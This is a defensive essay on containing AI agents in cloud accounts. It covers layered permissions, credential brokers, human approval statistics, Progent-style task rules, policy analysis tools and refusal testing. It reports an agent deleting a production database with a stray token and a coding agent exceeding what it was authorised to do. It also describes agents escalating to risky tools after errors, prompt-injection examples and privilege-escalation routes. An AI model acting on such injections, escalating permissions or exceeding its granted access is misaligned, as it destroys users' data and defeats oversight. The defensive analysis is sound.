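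Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, use a standard way to account for this, the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. If each layer fails with probability *q*, then *n* layers of the same kind all fail with a probability of about

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

If a fifth of failures are common-cause, β is 20%. With *q* at 10%, the common-cause part is 2% and the independent part 8%.

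| Layers | All failures independent | A fifth of failures common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two of the same kind | 1% | 2% + 0.64% ≈ 2.6% |
| Three of the same kind | 0.1% | 2% + 0.05% ≈ 2.1% |
| Two of the same kind and one separate | 0.1% | 2.64% × 10% ≈ 0.26% |

Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the chance that containment fails below 2%, because a common cause can defeat them all. Adding a separate layer that still works in that case cuts the chance by a factor of ten.

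The 10% is invented, and a β of one fifth is at the top of the range that Hauge and colleagues found for safety equipment in the oil and gas industry. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggest values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. An industry handbook from 2013 had used 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations had probably overstated the benefit of duplicate equipment. With β at 11%, two layers would fail together 1.9% of the time. These figures don't measure β for cloud permissions, which could well be higher for two policies written by the same author and evaluated by the same engine.

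The model is also crude because it assumes a common cause defeats every layer of the same kind. Rausand notes that some common causes defeat only part of a group. In those cases, a third similar layer would help more than the table indicates.

To find coupling factors, Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. For an agent, a deployer can ask who wrote each limit, whose software enforces it and which credential can switch it off. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found poor separation in four popular open-source agent systems, all of which run the code that controls file access with the same privileges as the code that processes the agent's input. An attacker who takes over the input code may therefore get past the file controls too.

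### Limits that the same provider enforces

Often the easiest layer to add is another policy at the same provider. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an organisation-wide deny applies even to an account's root user and to roles with full administrator permissions. A company can use an SCP to forbid deleting production databases and their backups. An agent then can't delete them, even if its role contains a careless wildcard or it finds an administrator's key for the same account.

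The policy also limits most of AWS's broad default roles, but not service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work. It doesn't restrict the use of keys for other providers. It fails if AWS's enforcement fails, since AWS evaluates the policy's deny rule and the agent's own role in the same way.

The main drawback of such a policy is that it could lock users out of services they need, so AWS strongly recommends testing it on a few accounts first. The company also has to keep its workloads out of the organisation's management account, where service control policies have no effect. Datadog found that 14% of organisations run virtual servers there, up from 9% in 2025.

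A deployer can also write a deny rule that applies only to agents. AWS gives an example that blocks every request sent through its managed MCP servers, and a narrower version could block only deletions. But an agent that can run commands may call AWS directly with the same credentials, and the rule would not apply to those requests.

A data perimeter is a set of rules that lets only the company's own identities reach its resources, and only from expected networks. It also stops those identities from using outsiders' resources. AWS's *Perimeter overview* lists service control policies, resource control policies and VPC endpoint policies as the three tools for building one. A VPC endpoint policy restricts what can pass through a private connection between the company's network and an AWS service.

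A perimeter can make a stolen key useless outside the company's network, as it would have at Capital One. It can also stop an agent from using a bucket that has the expected name but belongs to a stranger. But it would not stop an agent on the company's own network from deleting the company's own database, because the identity, the resource and the network are all trusted.

Datadog's estimate that 55% of organisations have a data perimeter is generous, because it includes any organisation with one relevant condition in one policy. Most organisations apply data perimeters to individual buckets.

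| Where the condition appears | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the policies below | 40% | 55% |
| S3 bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| VPC endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
| Service control policies | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policies | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If a company protects buckets one at a time, somebody has to remember to protect each new one. Organisation-wide policies avoid this, and 96% of the organisations already use AWS Organizations, which these policies require. Few companies use resource control policies even though AWS doesn't charge for them, perhaps partly because the policies don't cover every AWS service. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* counted 44 supported entries in August, which did not include Lambda, Bedrock or RDS, AWS's relational database service. The 2.3% leaves out companies' use of service control policies that simply forbid an operation.

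Giving the agent its own cloud account is a stronger measure because it limits which resources a mistake can affect. A wildcard in the agent's role then covers only resources in that account, unless another account has granted the role access. The same applies to broad defaults. Google's service agents could read every bucket in their project, but this would have exposed little in a project that held only the agent's files.

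A separate account may limit the damage even from a flaw in how the provider enforces roles, as long as the provider still keeps accounts apart. It would not have contained the Entra ID flaw, which allowed access from one organisation to another. It also doesn't help if somebody leaves a key to the production account where the agent can read it. The deployer has to maintain a second set of roles and copy or share whatever data the agent needs, and the agent can still leak those copies.

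### Keeping keys and destinations out of reach

A credential broker is a program that holds long-lived credentials so that the agent doesn't have to. Some brokers issue the agent a short-lived credential for each task. For example, Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. The app's permanent key stays with the broker.

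This greatly reduces the number of stored keys, but the issued token's permissions can't be narrower than the provider's scopes. If Railway had offered hour-long tokens with the same permissions, PocketOS's agent would still have had far more time than it needed.

Other brokers send the request themselves and never give the agent a credential. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that runs each tool server in its own container, with separate files and processes. It puts a secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never in the agent's. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, though they report no security test.

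The conclusion about leaks is plausible if the containers work as described. However, the agent's access also depends on which requests each tool server will carry out. If a server has a broad token and a tool for sending any request, the agent can do anything the token allows.

A broker that checks each operation can refuse a `volumeDelete` request even when the token would permit it. This can make up for a provider's coarse scopes. It also protects against some enforcement flaws, because the forbidden request never reaches the provider. However, the broker is another service to build and run, and it needs rules for every operation the agent needs to perform. It is also an attractive target for attackers because it holds all the credentials.

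The agent can bypass a broker if it finds another key and can contact the provider directly. A network limit can block that route by letting the agent's machine connect only to listed addresses. The limit should sit outside the provider's IAM, so that no cloud credential the agent finds can change it. Agyn gives each agent a temporary network identity that lets it reach only the services its policy permits. The platform deletes that identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes.

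Network limits restrict which destinations an agent can reach, so they do little to control what it does at a provider it has to contact. A machine that can reach GitHub's API for one repository can reach it for every repository. An agent that needs S3 could upload the company's files to an attacker's bucket unless a VPC endpoint policy prevents it. OpenAI's agents edited the German wiki because a filter on the type of request did not restrict which sites they could change.

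The other drawback of isolated environments is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about its coding agent, describes them as safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

### How much does human approval catch?

Human approval is a separate layer that can stop a request before it reaches the provider, whatever is wrong with the policies or the software, but in practice people approve almost everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate from Anthropic's account of auto mode, which attributes it to approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after many prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the rate as 97%.

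In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, experimenters paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most commands are harmless.

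Anthropic then tested auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, on the same commands. The published counts are enough to work out how the two kinds of review overlapped.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the model both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, close to the 9.5% expected if their failures were independent. Yet adding the person to the model would have caught only six more commands, because people missed 86% of all commands. People also did worse on the commands the model missed, rejecting 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

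The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer with a real database at stake might check more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its own product. The model did less well in an earlier test on real incidents, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

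Anthropic deliberately removed one coupling factor between the agent and the model that reviews its commands. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. A hidden instruction in those pages or files therefore can't mislead the reviewer directly. The agent and reviewer are both Claude models, however, so they could share a blind spot.

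Approval probably works better for a few important decisions than for a stream of commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reviewing plans, because people reject them for many reasons besides danger. Reviewers also need to see what is at stake. The request that deleted PocketOS's database named a volume only by its identifier, so most reviewers would not have known what they were approving. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, which is sensible as long as nobody relies on it as the main protection.

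### Making a deletion reversible

The remaining layers let the harmful request succeed but make the loss temporary. With delayed deletion, the provider keeps deleted data for a set period, such as Railway's 48 hours. This costs little more than the storage. It works whether the deployer granted too much access or the provider's scopes were too coarse, unless the same credential can also shorten the delay.

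The delay before permanent deletion has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. If it ran from five on Friday afternoon to five on Sunday, the data would be gone before most offices reopened. A delay also doesn't protect data that an agent has overwritten or leaked. And because the provider's software enforces the delay, a flaw in that software could defeat both the access check and the delay.

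A backup with another provider, under separate credentials, is the only layer here that can survive all three kinds of failure without relying on anyone to recognise a dangerous request. Even an agent with full control of the company's cloud account can't delete a copy the account doesn't control. The company can still lose whatever changed since the last copy, and the newest one PocketOS's founder could find was three months old.

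The separation fails if the job that makes the copies runs in the production account with a key that can also delete them, because an agent that finds this key can destroy both the database and its backups. The job should have a key that can only add new copies. The company also has to pay for storage and transfer, and the backups are a second place from which the data could leak.

The table sets each layer against the three kinds of failure. "Excess grant" includes stray keys, and "broad scope" includes provider defaults.

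| Layer | What it stops | Main cost | Excess grant | Broad scope | Enforcement flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide deny | Named operations in the accounts it covers | Testing, risk of blocking real work | Yes, except keys for other providers | Mostly | No |
| Data perimeter | Use of keys from outside, access to strangers' resources | Conditions in many policies | Partly | Partly | No |
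| Separate account | Access to the company's other accounts | Copying data, more administration | Yes, except keys for other accounts | Yes | Sometimes |
| Broker that issues short-lived keys | Long-lived keys within the agent's reach | Another service to run | Stray keys only | No | No |
| Broker that sends requests itself | Operations that its rules exclude | Rules for every operation | Yes, if the agent has no other route | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise |
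| Network limit | Contact with unlisted addresses | Constant upkeep | If the provider is unlisted | If the provider is unlisted | If the provider is unlisted |
| Human approval | Requests that a person recognises as dangerous | Time and attention | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if noticed in time | Storage | Unless the agent can end the delay | Unless the agent can end the delay | Not reliably |
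| Backup with another provider | Permanent loss of all but recent data | Storage, a second place to protect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Authority that changes with the task

These limits mostly stay the same across tasks, so they have to allow whatever any task might need. Researchers have designed systems that narrow an agent's authority for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a program between the agent and its tools to check every tool call against a list of rules. An AI model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

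In an example of Progent's use, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows the agent to send email.

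The hidden instruction might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect at once if they only narrow what the agent may do, but need approval if they allow anything more.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of such attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful on both. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which helps because people pay less attention as prompts pile up. An approver who accepts nearly everything would still let an attacker's change through. A deployer can also have Progent refuse every expansion of permissions, but the agent then can't complete some legitimate tasks.

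Progent blocks a forbidden call before the provider receives it, so it does not need the provider to enforce scopes correctly. However, it assumes that the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls that its rules can describe. A single call that runs a Python script can do almost anything, so a rule that allows such calls restricts very little. Such loose rules are common. By June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed any script in a language such as Python.

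*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output. Its checks would therefore not stop an agent from giving a user false advice, as Meta's agent did.

Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, charges an agent for any authority beyond the small baseline it starts with. The agent leases this authority from a broker, paying from a budget that refills over time. Reading costs less than writing, and writing costs less than administration. The price also rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and a public channel together. The agent can see these prices when it plans.

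In the worked example, an agent fixing a failing build first leases read access to diagnose the fault, then adds write access for six minutes. This uses 93 units, whereas leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another task, the agent receives a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. The broker blocks publication outright, and the budget runs out after the agent has gained access to eight private repositories.

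Parkinson and colleagues generated the example with a short simulation and say it is not an empirical result. They have not shown that agents would respond to the prices. Their guarantees also assume that every action the agent can take goes through the broker and that the provider enforces the scopes of the tokens it issues. The first assumption fails if the agent can use a token left in a forgotten file, and the second fails if the provider's enforcement has a flaw.

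In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe Omega, a system they built to run agents without trusting the cloud operator. Omega uses hardware that protects the agents' memory even from the company that owns the machine, and it checks each agent's actions outside the agent's own environment. They report that its policies prevented a range of attacks in a benchmark for MCP. Omega can stop its own agents from sending a forbidden request, but it doesn't protect external services, so it can't make a hosted database refuse such a request from somebody else.

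| Design | Evidence so far | Needs the provider to enforce scopes? |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tested on two attack benchmarks | No, for calls that its rules block |
| Elastic least privilege | Worked example only | Yes |
| Omega | Built and tested on an attack benchmark | No, for actions that its policies block |

The benchmark results concern attacks, so they provide little evidence about an agent that reaches for a stronger tool because an ordinary one has failed. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing their idea on ToolPrivBench, which measures this behavior. Harm that builds up over many permitted calls is also largely unsolved. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify two main gaps in current designs, which are limits on such accumulation and enforcement while the agent is running. The budget in elastic least privilege is an attempt to fill the first gap.

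### One agent, one cloud and one database

A small company might keep its customer records in one RDS database in its only AWS account and run a coding agent on a developer's laptop. It can't do everything at once, so I would suggest this order.

1. Copy the database every night to storage at another provider. Keep the keys that can delete those copies off the laptop and out of AWS.
2. Run the agent in a container that can't read the developer's files or saved logins. Give it a database login that can only read, preferably from a copy without customers' personal details.
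3. Set up an AWS organisation with separate accounts for production and the agent, and run nothing in the management account.
4. Add an organisation-wide policy that denies deletion of the production database and its snapshots (AWS's stored copies) to every role except one that the agent can't use.
5. Limit the container's network access to the addresses that the agent's work requires.
6. Require a person's approval for changes to the production database's structure and for deployments, and for little else.

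The backup comes first because it works even if the company has misunderstood its own permissions. The database login comes before the AWS policies because IAM controls only part of what can happen to a database. AWS checks these policies when somebody tries to delete the database server. But if an agent has an ordinary database password with full rights, it can delete every row with a database command, and the policy in step 4 will not stop it.

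On the invented figures used earlier, 2.6% of attempts to delete the server would get past both a narrow role and an organisation-wide deny. Adding a separate backup that fails one time in ten would reduce the chance of permanent loss to 0.26%, but it would not reduce the chance of a leak. If the records are medical, or if a leak would harm the company more than losing them, the company should start with steps 2 and 5.

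A full data perimeter can wait, because AWS's *IAM Data Perimeters* presents it as a mechanism that enterprises use across many accounts, and resource control policies don't yet cover RDS. A broker that checks each request can also wait while the agent uses only AWS, where policies can already allow one operation and deny another. It becomes worthwhile if the company adds a provider whose tokens can't be limited to specific operations, as was true of the Railway tokens PocketOS used.

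## How can a deployer test the boundary before relying on it?

Every layer of protection depends on correct setup, and a deployer can check much of this before an agent starts work. Analysing the policies can cover every request they might allow, but it does not test whether the provider enforces them. Sending forbidden requests tests both the policies and their enforcement, but only for the requests the deployer thinks to send. Monitoring shows what the agent does, though sometimes too late to prevent harm.

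### Asking about every request at once

AWS's tool Zelkova checks an access policy by translating it into a logical formula and using a solver to find out whether any request could satisfy it. This avoids having to list the requests an agent might send and check each one against the policy. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) reports that customers who try listing requests soon find it intractable. A file name can be almost any text, so there are too many possible requests to list.

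A policy allows a request if at least one of its allow statements (*A*) matches the request and none of its deny statements (*D*) does:

allowed = (*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

Each statement is a condition on the identity *p*, the operation *a* and the resource *r*. For a policy that lets an agent read the files in the bucket `team-reports`, the condition on *a* and *r* is

*a* = "s3:GetObject" ∧ *r* begins with "team-reports/"

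To check this policy, the deployer writes a second one that describes the most the agent should ever be able to do. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies

granted(*p*, *a*, *r*) ∧ ¬intended(*p*, *a*, *r*)

A deployer can test the boundary with a formula that is satisfied by any request the actual policy allows but the intended policy forbids. If no request satisfies the formula, the policy grants no more access than intended. Suppose the agent is not meant to delete files, but somebody has changed the permitted operation to `s3:*`, which allows every S3 operation. A request to delete a file then satisfies the formula, and the check fails.

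This method can catch mistakes that a careful reader would miss. In one of Backes and colleagues' examples, a message queue should accept messages from only one source. The administrator writes the condition with the prefix `ForAllValues`, which checks the source only if the request includes one. A request without a source passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks the queue as open to the world.

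Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle, and a deployer should treat that answer as a failed check.

### Why one policy at a time is not enough

Checking each policy separately can give the wrong answer. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a role called Ace in AWS account 111 tries to read a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy gives access to account 111 but doesn't mention Ace. That policy alone doesn't allow Ace's request, but AWS will allow it if Ace's own policy does, because a grant to an account lets the account's administrator pass the access on. Someone who checked only the bucket's policy would then wrongly conclude that Ace had no access.

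Barnett and colleagues compared their combined model with AWS's real engine on about 1,500 test cases, and the two always agreed. The tests also revealed two unusual cases that AWS's documentation had not captured, so even a deployer who followed the documentation could have misjudged them.

AWS customers can run this kind of combined analysis with IAM Access Analyzer. In June 2025, AWS extended it to show which users and roles inside an organisation can reach chosen storage buckets and databases (AWS, 2025). A deployer can select the production database and check whether the agent's role can reach it. The analysis accounts for permissions boundaries and organisation policies as well as the policies on the role and the resource.

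According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool does not report access by AWS's own services. It also can't detect a key to another account stored in a file on the agent's machine.

Deployers can also check a policy before they save it. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes commands that test whether an edited policy grants anything its old version did not, and whether a policy grants a particular operation. A deployer could run both checks automatically and block any change that fails.

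### Permissions that lead to more permissions

A role that can't delete a database may still be able to acquire permission to do so. In *TAC*, Hu, Wang and colleagues reviewed the more than 14,000 operations that AWS supports and found five ways for an identity to gain permissions. They describe these with 219 templates, each listing the operations that let permissions pass from one type of identity to another.

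| Way to gain permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for them directly | Attach a new policy to oneself | 15 |
| Have another service grant them | Update a deployment so that it changes a function's role | 149 |
| Join something that has them | Add oneself to a group | 6 |
| Run code under another identity | Replace the code of a Lambda function | 42 |
| Take over another identity's credentials | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

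Suppose an agent is allowed to replace the code of a Lambda function. TAC adds the permissions of that function's role to the agent's, since the new code would run with them. If one of the added permissions lets the agent create a key for an administrator, TAC adds the administrator's permissions too. It continues until it reaches the permission that worries the deployer or finds nothing new to add.

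Hu and colleagues compared TAC with three existing detectors on 533 configurations, each containing at least one such chain. The table shows how many each detector missed.

| Detector | 500 generated configurations | 31 public examples | 2 from real companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PMapper | 60 (12%) | 9 (29%) | 2 |
| Pacu | 100 (20%) | 10 (32%) | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 130 (26%) | 12 (39%) | 2 |

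PMapper only tracks which users and roles can act as one another, so it misses chains that involve running code or taking over credentials. Pacu looks for 21 known patterns. Both real configurations had chains of five or more steps, which none of the three older tools could follow.

TAC's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because an AI model generated the 500 configurations from AWS's documentation and earlier studies, which Hu and colleagues also used for their templates. Two real companies are also too few to support a rate. Every configuration contained a chain, so the experiment did not test for false alarms on safe ones, although an administrator can check the steps TAC lists for each chain. AWS will also add operations that need new templates. The failures of the older detectors are more useful to a deployer, because they show that a clean report from one of those tools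 is weak evidence of safety.

### Sending requests that should fail

A refusal test sends a request that the provider should refuse and checks that it is refused. Only a live test like this can reveal an enforcement flaw, because policy analysis assumes the provider's software enforces policies correctly. AWS's policy simulator can't reveal one either, because it never sends a real request. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* notes that the simulator also omits resource control policies, and recommends checking its results against the live environment.

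The tester should use the agent's own credentials on the machine where the agent will run, because the result may depend on the network or session. The target should be a worthless decoy, in case the request succeeds, and the same policies must cover the decoy and the real resource. PocketOS would have learned little from a decoy in its staging environment, because the token its agent found also worked in production. A decoy volume in production would have revealed the danger.

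*AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) describes an automated test by Mitigant, a company that sells such tests. The test creates two disposable agents in an AWS account and gives one of them the broad role that AWS's starter toolkit used to generate. That agent tries to access the other's image and memory, use its code interpreter and send it instructions. Torkura reports that all four attempts succeeded. The test takes about four minutes, including removing both agents. The role allowed all four actions, so the result confirms how broad the role was but doesn't show that AWS failed to enforce its limits.

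A refusal is evidence of a working boundary only if the boundary caused it. According to AWS's *GetObject*, a request for a file that doesn't exist gets the error "access denied" if the sender has no permission to list the bucket. A tester who mistypes a file name may therefore conclude that the agent can't read files in the bucket when it can. To avoid this, the tester should send the same request from an identity that has access and make sure it succeeds.

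Error messages can now help a deployer test the boundary. In January, AWS (2026) began naming the responsible policy in error messages when an explicit deny blocks a request within an account or organisation. It extended this to S3 on 13 August, according to Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026).

One layer of access control can still hide a misconfiguration in another. If an organisation-wide policy denies all deletions, AWS will refuse the agent's request to delete a file even if the agent's role mistakenly allows it, so the deployer has to check the role's policy separately. To test the organisation-wide policy, the deployer should send the request from a test role that allows deletion.

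The tests should also cover every interface the agent could use. At Railway, a test in the dashboard alone would have missed that the 48-hour delay did not apply to the API. A provider that refuses one operation may also still allow others. In *Things you wish you didn't need to know about S3*, the security company Plerion admits that it once relied on checking only that S3 refused to list a bucket's files.

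The deployer should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes a managed policy, a default role or an interface. When the deployer changes a policy, it should wait for the change to take effect before testing.

Refusal tests leave a lot unchecked. Customers who tested their own agents' credentials would not have found the Entra ID flaw, because it let in tokens from other organisations. The tests also don't cover stray keys, so the deployer should search the agent's machine for credentials and repeat the tests with each one it finds. The tests show only what the agent could do. To learn what it would do, a deployer can make the agent's ordinary tools fail and see whether it tries to use a decoy. In ToolPrivBench, errors made agents much more likely to use risky tools.

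### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose a deployer picks 300 forbidden requests at random and the provider refuses them all. If the provider wrongly allowed a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 tests, this comes to about 1%.

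| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Sending one request 300 times does not count as 300 tests, because an access check normally gives the same answer each time.

The bound applies only to requests chosen the same way as the tests, and an agent looking for a way to finish its task doesn't choose at random. Suppose the provider should refuse 10,000 possible requests but wrongly allows exactly one of them. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. An agent that tries a different request each time, at ten a second, will find it within 17 minutes. It will probably need far less time if it reads the documentation or learns from error messages.

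Choosing tests by type is therefore better than choosing them at random. Barnett and colleagues rejected random tests because most of the policies and requests they produced would have been meaningless, and instead covered every combination of policy types and outcomes. A deployer can do something similar on a smaller scale. Six operations on three resources through three interfaces make 54 tests, few enough to run every night. Passing them all rules out 54 specific mistakes, though it doesn't give a failure rate.

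The deployer can also tell a capable agent to look for exceptions among the decoys, with its network access restricted so that it can't repeat what happened at AISI. If the agent finds nothing, that is evidence only about that model in the time it had. A later model may do better, so the deployer should repeat the test when changing models.

### Watching the agent at work

A deployer can use logs to spot an agent testing its limits. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records refused requests, and a sudden run of refusals from one agent suggests it has met an obstacle and is looking for a way around it. But an agent that misuses a permission it already has produces no refusals. PocketOS's agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway accepted it. A deployer therefore also needs alerts for successful requests that the agent has no reason to make, such as deletions or calls to a service it has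 never used. Decoys also help, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open one, so a single successful read justifies an alert.

The default logs may not contain the records a deployer needs. Torkura found that CloudTrail did not record the most important steps of the AgentCore test, including reading and changing the other agent's memory, until the customer turned on an additional type of logging. Even then, CloudTrail hid the contents, so an investigator could have proved that one agent wrote to another's memory, but not what it wrote.

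Permissions can also change after the deployer tests them. AWS Config, a service that tracks changes to resources, can rerun a Zelkova check whenever a resource's policy changes. Access Analyzer may take up to 30 minutes to report new outside access after a policy change. If the change is to a resource control policy, it may take until the next periodic scan, up to 24 hours later. A daily scan can miss a short-lived mistake. AWS's accidental grant of file access to its support role in 2021 lasted just over eight and a half hours, and a scan at a random time each day would have a 36% chance of catching a mistake that long. A deployer can learn of changes sooner by setting alerts for policy changes. It can also save copies of the managed policies and default roles its agents use and compare them with the current versions every day.

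Deployers also need to practise revoking the agent's access. In a drill, a test program reads a decoy file once a second with a copy of the agent's credential while somebody tries to cut off its access. The main result is the time from the first alert to the last successful read. This includes the time people take to notice the alert and work out which credential to revoke, which may well be longer than the provider's own delay. The program should keep trying for a while after the first refusal, because some of the provider's servers may still accept the credential. A weekend drill would show whether anybody is watching for alerts then.

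### A test list for one bucket

Suppose an agent's role has one permission, `s3:GetObject` on the files in the `team-reports` bucket, and no other policy gives the agent further permissions. The deployer puts one decoy file in that bucket and another in a second bucket in the same account. The deployer also creates an empty bucket in a separate account it owns, with a policy that accepts uploads from the agent's role. AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* lists the permissions needed for the S3 requests below.

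| Request | Permission required | Expected answer | What a different answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the decoy in `team-reports` | `s3:GetObject` | Allowed | The test is faulty or another policy interferes, so the refusals below prove little |
| Read a file that doesn't exist | `s3:GetObject` | "Access denied" | "Not found" means the agent can list the bucket |
| List the files | `s3:ListBucket` | Refused | The agent can find files whose names nobody gave it |
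| Read an old version of the decoy | `s3:GetObjectVersion` | Refused | The agent can read text that somebody has since removed |
| Upload a new file | `s3:PutObject` | Refused | The agent can add files and probably overwrite reports |
| Delete the decoy | `s3:DeleteObject` | Refused | The agent can delete reports |
| Copy the decoy to the bucket in the other account | `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject` | Refused | The agent can copy reports out of the account |
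| Replace the bucket's policy with an identical one | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | Refused | The agent can give itself or outsiders more access |
| Read the decoy in the second bucket | `s3:GetObject` on that bucket | Refused | The role covers too many buckets, or the second bucket's policy lets the agent in |
| Create an access key for a decoy user | `iam:CreateAccessKey` | Refused | The agent can act as another user |
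| Read the decoy in `team-reports` without credentials | None, if the bucket is public | Refused | Anybody can read the reports |
| Read the decoy after revocation | `s3:GetObject` | Refused within the time set for the drill | The deployer can't stop the agent as fast as it planned |

If AWS allows a request that it should have refused, the deployer should first look for a policy that permits it, including policies on the bucket itself. If there is one, somebody granted too much access. If there is none, the deployer should wait a minute and try again, in case AWS was still using an old policy. If the request still succeeds, the likely cause is an enforcement flaw, and the deployer should report it to AWS and keep the agent away from that account until AWS has fixed it.
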